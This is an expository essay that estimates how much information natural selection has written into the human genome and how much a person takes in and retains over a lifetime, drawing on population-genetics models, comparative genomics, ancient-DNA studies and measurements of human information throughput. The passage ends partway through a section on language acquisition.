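The supply of mutations is another reason for doubt. In their model of a single site with recurring mutation, information builds up over roughly one divided by the mutation rate. Yudkowsky used a rate of 10⁻⁸ per base per generation for mammals, which makes that period 100 million generations. A million generations is a hundredth of that. Unless a population already had a great deal of useful variation, it might have had too few useful mutations for such fast gains, however efficient selection was.

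### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Selection also has to preserve the information it has already added, because every generation introduces new copying errors. This limits how much information selection can maintain in a genome, and Yudkowsky tried to calculate that limit.

Yudkowsky started from an old rule in population genetics, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death. A mutation that gives each carrier a 0.01% chance of dying from it may spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. If the number of harmful mutations in a population stays steady, each new one must eventually cause about one death, or one failure to reproduce, regardless of the size of its effect. He concluded that preserving an unimportant base requires as much selection as preserving an important one.

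He assumed that mammals have about one bit of selection per generation. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, that much selection could protect at most about 10⁸ bases. At two bits per base, that gives 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes. He inferred that nearly all the DNA that looked like junk really was junk.

He then wrote a short simulation to check the argument. Each pair of parents had four children, each child received a random mixture of its parents' genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. With a mutation probability of 0.1 per site, his argument implied that selection could maintain 10 good sites, but the simulated population maintained 20.

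Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried a range of mutation rates, with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites. The number of good sites increased with the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than the inverse, as expected from the original argument. Yudkowsky asked whether 300 generations had been long enough for the population to settle, so Dai ran it for 5,000 and got much the same result. In a population of 100, about a third fewer sites stayed good, but the inverse-square pattern remained. At a mutation rate of 0.005, about 947 of the 1,000 sites stayed good in the larger population, compared with a limit of 200 under the original argument.

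The rule about mutations and deaths still held. According to the summary on LessWrong, one death can remove many mutations at once. Individuals differ in how many harmful mutations they carry, and selection tends to eliminate those with the most. If the average is M, random mixing produces a spread of about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by an amount on the order of √M.

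In Dai's run at a mutation rate of 0.005, each child received about five new mutations, and the average individual carried about 53 bad sites. Random mixing alone would give a standard deviation of about seven bad sites, but selection narrowed it to about six. Removing the worse half lowered the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about five bad sites, which balanced the new mutations.

This result depends on recombination. Another reader changed the program to asexual reproduction and reported that the relation became linear again, with much less information preserved. Yudkowsky added a warning to his post and withdrew his calculation, though he still thought the evidence favored a gain of about one bit per generation. The failure of the 25-megabyte limit doesn't show that most human DNA is useful, because a genome may contain less information than selection could maintain.

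### Breeding flies to send a message

The computer scientist Chris Watkins derived the inverse-square relation mathematically. His *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008) also defines genetic information in a way that answers the complaint that the term is vague.

He imagines a geneticist, Alice, who wants to send a message from prison. She can catch wild fruit flies and choose which ones breed, but she can't edit their DNA. After many generations she releases the flies, and her colleague Bob catches one, sequences its genome and decodes the message. Alice can write the message only through selection, so the most information she can send is the *channel capacity* of selective breeding.

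Bob may catch only one fly. If he could examine the whole population, Alice could encode the message in the proportions of different types, and no single fly would contain more than a small part of it. Bob is limited to one fly because each animal has to develop from the information in its own genome, so the capacity corresponds to the genotype level of Hledík and colleagues.

In Watkins's model, each fly's genome has L two-state sites. Alice chooses a target genome and in each generation breeds from the half of the population that matches it best. Each site then mutates with a small probability u. For simplicity, each site of a child comes from a separately chosen parent, which mixes the genes as thoroughly as possible.

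Selection can keep every site correct in a genome of up to about 0.69 ÷ u sites, which gives a capacity of one bit per site. With u = 0.001, the limit is about 690 bits. The chemist Manfred Eigen found this limit while studying early life, and Yudkowsky's bound has the same form.

In a much longer genome, selection can't keep every site correct, but it can make the correct state somewhat more common than the wrong one. Let p be the probability that a site matches the target. Mutation pushes p back toward one half, and the two forces balance when, for very long genomes:

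p − ½ ≈ 0.2 ÷ (u × √L)

Each site then contributes about 2.9 × (p − ½)² bits. Making the genome four times as long halves the bias at each site and so quarters the information per site, but there are four times as many sites. The length cancels, and the total approaches a constant:

capacity ≈ 0.11 ÷ u²

With u = 0.001 and a million sites, each site matches the target about 69% of the time and contributes a tenth of a bit. Together the sites carry about 100,000 bits, nearly 150 times as much as the short genome in which every site is correct. Watkins also simulated populations of 500 in which each child had two parents, and found that the capacity was somewhat lower but still far above that of asexual breeding at low mutation rates.

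Watkins derived a capacity of order ln(N) ÷ u for an asexual population of size N. A larger population helps very little, because the capacity rises only with the logarithm of N. To match the sexual capacity, N would have to grow exponentially with 1 ÷ u, which is impossible at realistic mutation rates.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had noted that a genome with an error-correcting code could escape the bound, but he doubted that evolution had found one. Such codes spread each message over many symbols so that a few errors don't destroy it. Watkins argues that a long genome with a weak bias at each site is, in a sense, already an error-correcting code. No single site matters much, so a mutation at any one does little damage.

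### Applying the result to populations of human size

Watkins's inverse-square capacity requires a population larger than about 1 ÷ (4u), which is 25 million individuals at a mutation rate u of 10⁻⁸. That is far more than an effective size of 10,000. Hledík and colleagues therefore worked out how much information smaller populations can maintain relative to the cost of selection.

If selection is strong at every site, a population can maintain about 0.69 ÷ u bits per unit of cost. At the mammalian mutation rate, this is about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes, the same order of magnitude as the failed 25-megabyte bound. If selection is weak and the sites recombine freely, the figure rises to about N ÷ u, or 10¹² bits per unit of cost. Even at a cost of 0.03, the population could then maintain 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, five times as much as the human genome can store, so the length of the genome would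 set the limit before mutation did.

The weak-selection result held in a simulated population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each good allele gave an advantage of 1%. Good alleles ended up at roughly two-thirds frequency, so each site contained only 0.088 bits, but the 1,000 sites together contained 88. The cost was 0.0012 bits per generation, which gives 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the theoretical maximum of 74,000. Fitness in this simulation was the product of the effects of all the sites, so the result doesn't depend on strictly additive fitness.

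The amount of information a population can maintain at a given cost of selection depends on recombination and on selection being weak. In a simulation with 10,000 sites, the population maintained less information at any given cost when the sites could not recombine. Even with recombination, the information maintained per unit of cost fell once the cost reached about 0.1. When selection is that strong, an allele's success depends partly on which other alleles share its genome, and this interferes with selection on the allele itself. Still stronger selection preserved even less information, because it removed useful variation at other sites.

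Real genomes probably combine both regimes. Watkins accepts that the old limit of about 1 ÷ u applies to the parts that must be almost exactly right for a cell to work. He suggests that the DNA that controls when and where genes are active could tolerate a more diffuse code, since many sites might each have a slight influence. But the capacity he derives assumes the most favorable relation between genes and fitness, and he did not know whether such codes would arise by themselves or remain stable under natural selection.

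## What selection has written into the human genome, and how fast

The theoretical limits on how much information selection can add to a genome range from a few hundredths of a bit to several hundred bits per generation. Geneticists can now estimate what selection has done in practice by comparing the genomes of hundreds of species and reading DNA from people who died thousands of years ago. The two quantities to estimate are the amount of information that selection maintains in the human genome and the rate at which it adds to that amount.

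### How much of the genome selection protects

The genome's 3 billion base pairs can store at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. To find the part that selection maintains, biologists usually look for signs of *purifying selection*, the removal of harmful mutations. If a stretch of DNA has changed much less than it would have by chance, changes there have probably been harmful, so the stretch probably does something useful.

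*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove bases. These mutations accumulate at random in DNA without a function, so the lengths of the undisturbed stretches between them follow a predictable pattern. Pairs of mammalian genomes share many more long undisturbed stretches than this pattern predicts, and the excess gives the amount of functional DNA the two species have in common.

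That amount falls with evolutionary distance because DNA gains and loses functions over time. Humans share about 111 million bases of such DNA with horses but only about 69 million with mice. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the functional DNA outside protein-coding sequences turns over in about 130 million years, compared with more than a billion years for protein-coding sequences. By extending the trend to a distance of zero, they estimated that humans today have 220 to 286 million functional bases, or 7.1% to 9.2% of the genome. The ENCODE project had earlier labeled about 80% of the genome functional, but it counted any DNA that showed biochemical activity in at least one of its tests.

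Newer comparisons cover far more species and score individual bases. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* reports that about 13% of the genome is under some degree of purifying selection across 240 mammals, and 3.53% passes a strict threshold. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* estimates that 5.1% of the genome lies in elements conserved across primates. The table converts these estimates to megabytes.

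| Estimate | Share of genome | Bases | Size at two bits per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues | 7.1–9.2% | 220–286 million | 55–72 MB |
| 240 mammals, some constraint | about 13% | about 390 million | about 98 MB |
| 240 mammals, strict threshold | 3.53% | 101 million | 25 MB |
| 239 primates, conserved elements | 5.1% | 157 million | 39 MB |

The estimates differ partly because the methods detect different things. Close relatives such as primates have had little time to diverge, so an unchanged base is only weak evidence of selection. Distant relatives provide stronger evidence, but only about functions they still share. *Population genetic models of GERP scores suggest pervasive turnover of constrained sites* finds that common thresholds for GERP, a popular conservation score, miss over half of the noncoding sites where selection removes mutations in humans. Comparisons between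 species entirely miss functions unique to humans. Schrider and Kern (2015), in *Inferring Selective Constraint from Population Genomic Data Suggests Recent Regulatory Turnover*, instead used DNA variation among living people and identified many candidate regions that gained or lost a function in the human lineage.

### Why counting protected sites misleads

All the sizes in the table assume that every protected site contains two bits put there by selection. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) call this assumption naive. Their own version of the count takes 7% of 700 megabytes and gets 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 English books. They then show that such a count can be badly wrong.

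The argument uses the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s to study how genes interact. A population starts with one random genome. Mutations change one site at a time, beneficial ones spread through the whole population, and evolution stops when every possible single change would be harmful. If the sites don't interact, each has one best letter, and a random genome has the wrong letter at about three-quarters of them. In a genome of 5 million sites, about the size of a bacterium's, selection therefore has to change nearly 4 million, so the final genome contains a great deal of information about what works.

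At the other extreme, every site affects every other, so changing one letter gives the genome an entirely new, random fitness. The expected number of beneficial substitutions before evolution stops is then:

ln(3 × number of sites − 1) = ln(15 million) ≈ 17

The logarithm appears because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A beneficial mutation produces a random genome from among those fitter than the current one, which on average divides the fraction of genomes that are fitter still by about 2.7. After 17 such mutations, only about one genome in 15 million is fitter. The current genome has 15 million neighbors that differ from it by one letter, so probably none of them is an improvement.

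At that point all 5 million sites are under purifying selection, but selection has changed only about one letter in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. By a rough calculation, selection has written about 24 bits, not the 10 million that the naive count gives. One genome in 15 million is fitter than all its neighbors, and narrowing the possibilities from all genomes to these takes log₂(15 million) bits.

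Real genomes fall between the two extremes, but the example shows that purifying selection at a site is evidence that a change would do harm now, not that selection chose the current base. There is another reason to expect an overcount, at least in the figures from insertions and deletions. Adding a base to a gene usually scrambles everything after it, while replacing one often leaves the protein unchanged. A site that selection protects from insertions may therefore contain much less than two bits.

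The count can also be too low, because it leaves out sites where selection is too weak to detect. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 weakly selected sites together held 88 bits. In their model, an advantage of one part in 100,000 puts about 0.007 bits into a site with two alleles when the population is 10,000. If selection that weak acted on all of the roughly 2.8 billion bases that Rands and colleagues' estimate leaves out, those bases would hold some 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Nobody knows how many bases are under such weak selection, and most may be under none.

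Peck and Waxman instead propose measuring *reproductive information*, or how much less uncertain an observer is about an organism's characteristics after taking natural selection into account, given the fitness of every possible type. This avoids counting sites and can use visible traits instead of DNA, but it needs fitness values that nobody could list for whole human genomes. For now, 50 to 100 megabytes is best read as the size of the DNA that selection protects. The amount of information selection has put there is probably smaller, by an unknown factor.

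### What changed on the human line

Most of that information is far older than humanity. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, about half of the roughly 30 million single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees arose on the human line. At two bits each, that half would come to nearly 4 megabytes. But most of these changes spread by drift, so an estimate of what selection wrote has to count only the adaptive ones.

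The standard method, the McDonald–Kreitman test, uses mutations that leave proteins unchanged as a baseline. Geneticists count protein-changing and silent mutations twice, once among the fixed differences between two species and once among the variants within one of them. If drift alone were at work, the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations would be about the same in both counts. An excess of protein-changing differences between species suggests that selection helped to spread some of them:

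adaptive share = 1 − (silent differences × protein-changing variants) ÷ (protein-changing differences × silent variants)

For example, suppose people today carry 200 protein-changing and 500 silent variants in some set of genes, and 1,000 silent differences separate the species. Drift would then produce about 400 protein-changing differences. If there are 500, the adaptive share is 20%.

Humans score low on this test. *Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice* (Halligan, Oliver and colleagues, 2010) cites estimates of at most 13% for humans and their close relatives, compared with 50% or more in fruit flies. *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis* finds shares above one half in most of the animals it covers, but primates are an exception. *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage* (Gayà-Vidal and Albà, 2014) finds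 0.2% across all human genes, but 40% in the genes that had evolved unusually fast on the human line.

These percentages are uncertain. Murga-Moreno, Casillas and colleagues (2024) explain in *An efficient and robust ABC approach to infer the rate and strength* that slightly harmful variants still circulating make the adaptive share look too low, while a long period of small population size can make it look too high. If each of the roughly 20,000 human genes has changed by about one amino acid (a building block of proteins) since the split, which is the right order of magnitude, the estimates imply 40 to 2,600 adaptive protein changes.

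Much of the adaptation outside proteins may lie in *human accelerated regions*, stretches of DNA that barely changed in other species and then changed quickly in humans. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 of them, averaging 260 bases long. Nearly all lie outside protein-coding DNA, and almost half may be enhancers, which increase the activity of particular genes. Fast change doesn't prove adaptation, since a region also changes faster when selection stops preserving it. *Transcription factor binding sites are frequently under accelerated evolution in primates* tested seven other groups of fast-changing sites and detected adaptive substitutions in only one, at a density similar to that of human accelerated regions.

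These findings would fit 1,000 to 10,000 adaptive substitutions on the human line. Under the classical count, a substitution that starts from one copy in 20,000 adds 14.3 bits, for a total of 14,000 to 143,000 bits, or 2 to 18 kilobytes. The human line split off about 6 million years ago, which is 240,000 generations of 25 years, so selection would have retained between 0.06 and 0.6 bits per generation. That range runs from near Haldane's figure of 0.05 to near Kimura's limit of one bit. The estimate leaves out slight shifts in frequency at many sites, which could add a lot.

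The number of these changes that affected the brain is harder to estimate. Many clearly served other purposes. Murga-Moreno and colleagues estimate that 57% of the amino-acid changes in proteins that interact with rhinoviruses, which cause colds, were adaptive (plausible range 36% to 84%). Early comparisons with chimpanzees found positive selection mostly in genes for immunity, the senses and reproduction. For the more recent past, *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* lists 42 amino-acid changes, in 36 genes, that everyone alive today appears to share and that Neanderthals and other archaic humans lacked. Another 605 are common but not universal, and there are thousands of changes in DNA that may regulate genes. Of the 1,000 to 10,000 changes, anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand could have affected the brain.

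### How much new brain design

Worden tried to estimate an upper limit on the brain's share from the speed of evolution. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago and must have had brains to process what they saw. Worden counts about 100 million generations since then, puts the limit on selection at about one bit per generation for the whole body, and assigns a tenth of that to the brain. By this estimate, the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

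The human brain has grown rapidly for only the last 2 million years, less than 1% of that time. Worden concludes that "at most only a few percent" of the human brain's design is new compared with other primates. On this view, the human brain has more circuits than other primates' brains but few new kinds of circuit.

A few percent is a high estimate under Worden's own assumptions. Two million years is about 80,000 human generations (he writes 10,000, which would make each one 200 years long). At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection would add 8,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a percent of his total. To reach 2.4%, it would have to add three bits per generation, all of them for the brain.

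The argument fails as a proof if the one-bit limit is wrong. At Hledík and colleagues' upper limit of 600 bits per generation, selection could write up to 48 million bits in 80,000 generations, several times Worden's figure for the entire brain. The argument is stronger as an estimate, because even the higher of the two rates calculated above, 0.6 bits per generation, would yield only 48,000 bits for the whole body in that time, or half a percent of Worden's total.

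A second weakness is that Worden assumes old information is never lost. If new changes partly overwrite old ones, the recent share is larger. Rands and colleagues' half-life of about 130 million years suggests that about 3% of functional noncoding DNA would have turned over since the split from chimpanzees. That figure is also a few percent, though it applies to the whole genome and measures change in DNA rather than in design.

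A small amount of new genetic information could still have a large effect. If every cell that gives rise to neurons divided one more time, the number of neurons would double, and the instruction might take only a few bits to specify. The study of the ancient enhancer describes an earlier experiment in which putting the human version of an enhancer called HARE5 into mice made the cells that produce neurons multiply more and enlarged the cortex. *So Fragile, So Human*, a review, describes a variant in another accelerated region that researchers linked to greater outgrowth of nerve fibers in human neurons.

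Some linguists, including Noam Chomsky, hold that language became possible through one sudden change, which let people combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases without limit. Worden replies that if this took 24 bits of new design, the chance of anyone in a population of about 8,000 having all 24 right is around 1 in 2,000. That is unlikely in a single generation but could plausibly happen over thousands. He also objects that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important change. That is little, but the mouse experiment suggests that small genetic changes sometimes have effects of that sort. A small increase in bits is therefore compatible with a large increase in ability, and also with genes having contributed little to that increase.

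### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA lets geneticists measure how allele frequencies changed over time instead of inferring it from living species. The largest such study, by Akbari and colleagues, found the 479 selected variants mentioned at the start. It used DNA from 15,836 ancient people in Europe and the Near East, spread over 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty is migration, since an allele can become common just because its carriers moved in. For each variant, the team therefore predicted people's alleles from their genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample, then tested whether including when they lived improved the prediction.

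The median selection strength among the 479 was 0.86%, with a range of 0.43% to about 4%. One allele that greatly increases the risk of celiac disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected against some infection. With a looser threshold, at which half of the signals would be false, the team found 7,689 candidates, which implies more than 3,800 real ones.

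Of the 31 signals that Colbran and colleagues found, 24 were in Europe, four in East Asia and three in the Americas. They attribute the difference from other European studies mainly to their stricter significance threshold. Their test also has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 2% advantage in Europe, and less elsewhere, so the lack of signals in Africa and South Asia is not evidence that selection was absent there.

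A rough calculation converts these findings to bits. In Akbari and colleagues' model, selection of median strength changes an allele's log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 0.0086 every two generations. Ten thousand years is about 345 generations of 29 years, so the total change is about 1.5. An allele that started at 13%, the median frequency of the rarer allele at these sites, would rise to 40%, a KL divergence of 0.32 bits. An allele that ended at 13% would have started near 3%, a divergence of 0.13 bits.

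| Assumption | Bits in 10,000 years | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 European signals, one bit each | 24 | 0.07 |
| 479 variants of median strength | 60–150 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 3,800 variants of median strength | 480–1,200 | 1.4–3.5 |

The last row is probably too high for those 3,800, since the fainter signals presumably reflect weaker selection. The calculation also assumes steady selection and independent sites. All the rows estimate retained information and fall within a factor of about ten of the long-run figure from the chimpanzee comparison.

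They also miss changes spread too thinly to show up at single sites. Akbari and colleagues looked for these by combining many variants that predict a trait in people today. The combined predictor of intelligence test scores rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly more than 2,000 years ago, and the signal vanished only after the team removed hundreds of sites. They warn against reading this as selection for intelligence, because the predictor comes from modern industrial societies and its variants overlap heavily with those that reduce the risk of diabetes. A similar test for brain volume found no signal.

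Only about 2% of the change in allele frequencies in the data came from steady selection in one direction. Drift and fluctuating selection caused the rest, and a KL divergence calculated from the raw frequencies would include that change too.

### How long a 1% advantage takes to spread

Few of these alleles are anywhere near taking over, as simple arithmetic would predict. In a population of 10,000 people, a new mutation is one copy among 20,000. Suppose that each copy gives a 1% advantage. The odds p ÷ (1 − p) then grow by 1% per generation, and at 29 years per generation the allele spreads like this:

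| Stage | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| One copy to 1% | 533 | 15,500 |
| 1% to 50% | 462 | 13,400 |
| 50% to 99% | 462 | 13,400 |
| 99% to all but one copy | 533 | 15,500 |
| Total | 1,990 | 57,800 |

If the 1% is the advantage of having two copies and one copy gives half of it, as in Akbari and colleagues' model, the total doubles to about 115,000 years. If each copy gives a 1% advantage, about 2% of such mutations survive, and chance shortens the process for those that do. They usually had a lucky start, and drift tends to eliminate the last copies of the old allele early. The standard formula gives an average of about 1,300 generations, or 38,000 years, for them to take over, which is still almost four times as long as people have been farming.

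Selection has rarely stayed constant for that long. Akbari and colleagues point out that if hundreds of alleles had been under such strong selection for tens of thousands of years, human populations would now have many fixed genetic differences, but earlier studies found only a handful. About a third of the favored alleles are the ancestral versions, and another third are mutations roughly ten times as old as they would be if selection had always favored them. Either selection kept changing direction, or it became unusually intense after farming spread, or both.

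Selection has sometimes reversed direction. A variant that makes people far more vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from near zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Selection was strong in both periods, but in the second it erased most of what it had written in the first. A similar reversal may be happening among living people. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence from Iceland that selection has made variants that predict more years of schooling less common over the last century, although their own data show a long-term increase.

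## How much a brain takes in and keeps in a lifetime

The genetic data suggest that selection retains between a few hundredths of a bit and a few bits per generation in human genes. Lifetime learning is harder to measure because nobody can yet tell from brain tissue what a person knows. Researchers instead record signals in nerves, time people on tasks and test their memories. Their estimates range from about two bits per second to more than a billion, mostly because they measure at different points between the eye and long-term memory.

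### What the senses deliver

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start with the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to color and bright light. One human cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye have a capacity of about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has a much smaller capacity. It contains about a million fibers, and each sends a train of brief electrical pulses called spikes. Recordings from many species give about 2 bits per spike, and strong stimulation can drive the fibers at an average of 50 spikes per second:

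1,000,000 fibers × 50 spikes per second × 2 bits per spike = 100 million bits per second

That is the most the nerve could transmit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the output of a human retina. By either figure, the retina's circuits remove more than nine-tenths of what the cones could transmit before the signal reaches the brain.

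The same paper reproduces an older table that puts touch at 1 million bits per second, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. Nobody has produced a modern estimate for touch as a whole, but vision takes in so much more that even a large error in the touch figure would hardly change the total.

All these figures measure raw input. At 10 million bits per second, one eye sends the brain about 580 billion bits in a 16-hour day, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ bits in 70 years.

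### About ten bits per second

People act on very little of this. Zheng and Meister estimate how little by asking how many different things a person could do next in a given task, counting only differences that affect the result. A skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute makes about ten keystrokes per second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would settle 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the text so far is uncertain by only about one bit per character:

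2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Meister explained the result another way in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. In the next second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, and picking one of 1,000 takes 10 bits. Typists seem to rely on the predictability of English, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type much more slowly than this. The New York Times (2024) cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

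Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it, to check whether slow fingers explain such a low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it in 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second for a step that doesn't require fast movement. In another contest, players memorize the order of a shuffled deck of cards and begin to recall it five minutes after first seeing it. A record holder learned the order, which amounts to 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds.

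| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing quickly between responses in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Tetris, expert level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional level | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |
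| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The rates in the table span a tenfold range, so "10 bits per second" gives only the order of magnitude. Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. The table lists 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speaking, though a listener has to keep up with a speaker. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) explains that speech carries about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words. Someone who knows the words may easily predict a sound that would surprise someone who knows only which sounds tend to follow others.

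This throughput, which is different from all four quantities called "bandwidth", measures the information people use at the time, whether or not they keep it. For example, a typist may remember nothing of a page an hour after typing it.

### Objections to the low figure

The main published objection to the estimate is that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that with those included, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate." But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

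The omission follows from the definition. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a single turn of a Rubik's cube, which requires placing the fingers, steadying the grip, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch. The measure counts only the choice of which face to turn, because the rest serves that choice. Jiang also notes that all the estimates come from people using ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks, which leaves open whether plans or meanings move through the brain at a faster rate.

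For lifetime learning, the objection matters only when movement produces lasting learning. A walker makes thousands of small corrections to stay upright, but each is over within a second, and an adult learns nothing from most of them. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle, however, keeps the skill for decades, and it involves balance, vision, posture and the handling of a particular machine. None of the estimates of lifetime learning includes such skills, and nobody seems to know how many bits they contain.

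Another objection is that images may train the visual system without the viewer's awareness. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of a possible 180. If their brains fully absorbed this restriction, they learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. The same 2 bits apply everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point.

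This works for simple regularities such as the angles of lines, but the calculation assumes that the visual system already represents angles and only has to learn which ones are common. It gives no figure for more complicated features, such as the differences between thousands of faces. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how large amounts of information could enter unconsciously, but that doesn't rule out the possibility.

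Photographic memory would be a clearer counterexample. One report described a person who could memorize an image of 10,000 random dots in two minutes and later combine it mentally with a second image to see a shape in depth. That would require close to 100 bits per second, but no supporting studies have appeared, and people with such an ability should be winning memory contests. Zheng and Meister also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If the artist placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, the rate would be only about 4 bits per second.

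Zheng and Meister use the throughput of 10 bits per second to calculate the most a person could learn from experience. Someone who took in information at that rate for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would accumulate 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

### What people still remember later

Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated in 1986 how much people retain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his approach, which treats memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. Landauer reanalyzed many experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, then took tests minutes to days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score.

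Landauer often compared the scores of people who had seen the material with those of people who had not, because people can guess some answers. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that rate adds up to 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the lifetime total as "somewhat over" 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

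Landauer also used other methods, which *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) summarizes. In one, he assumed that the brain stores each picture as a random code and inferred the code's length from scores on recognition tests. Suppose that someone has seen 2,500 pictures and must pick out the familiar one from a pair. With 10 bits there are only 1,024 possible codes, so a new picture's code will usually match one already in memory, and the person will do little better than guess. With 14 bits there are 16,384 possible codes, a false match occurs about 14% of the time, and the score rises to about 93%.

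Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture. In a later experiment, people saw 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, and the researchers estimated a code of 13.8 bits per picture, or 4.6 bits per second, about twice Landauer's overall rate. The estimate from a similar study of children aged four and six was 10.4 bits.

Landauer based another estimate on the number of dictionary words that Stanford students knew, using 30 to 50 bits for the sounds of each word. Mollica and Piantadosi report that all his estimates came out near a billion bits. This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because 40,000 words at 50 bits each make only 2 million bits, so reaching a billion from vocabulary requires assuming a great deal about what else people know.

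In 1988 the journal that had published the estimate ran a critique by L. Hunter. Landauer replied, according to the reply's title, that he had estimated how much people remember and not their underlying cognitive capacities. The amount people remember is the right quantity for the bandwidth ratio. A greater problem is that the tests measured retention only over minutes or days, so multiplying the rate by a lifetime assumes that people keep for decades whatever they still remember after a few days. On the other hand, a test can miss details that its questions don't cover, and Landauer did not measure physical skills.

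### One and a half megabytes of language

Language avoids the problem of delay, because adults demonstrably still know the words they learned as children. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how many bits an English speaker must have acquired by age 18. For each part of the language they used the same rule:

information learned = uncertainty before learning − uncertainty after learning

If all possibilities are equally likely at the start, this is the KL divergence between what the learner expects before and after learning. The estimate is of a stock, meaning the useful information the learner retains at a given time.

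| Part of the language | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is about 1.56 megabytes, or 1,900 bits per day for 18 years. Even by the low estimate, a child must retain about 120 bits every day, as much as 15 letters take up in ordinary computer text.

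For speech sounds, Mollica and Piantadosi used measurable cues such as the time between the opening of the lips and the start of vocal cord vibration, which distinguishes *b* from *p*. A newborn might expect any value humans can perceive, while an adult expects values close to the typical one for each sound. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that learning this takes about 5 bits per cue. With three cues per sound and 50 sounds, the total is about 750 bits.

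A word's sounds take fewer bits to encode when each sound is easier to predict from those before it. A model that uses only how common each sound is needs 43 bits for an average word, while one that also uses the three preceding sounds needs 16. Because the number was still falling as more preceding sounds were included, Mollica and Piantadosi guessed 10 bits per word, for a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

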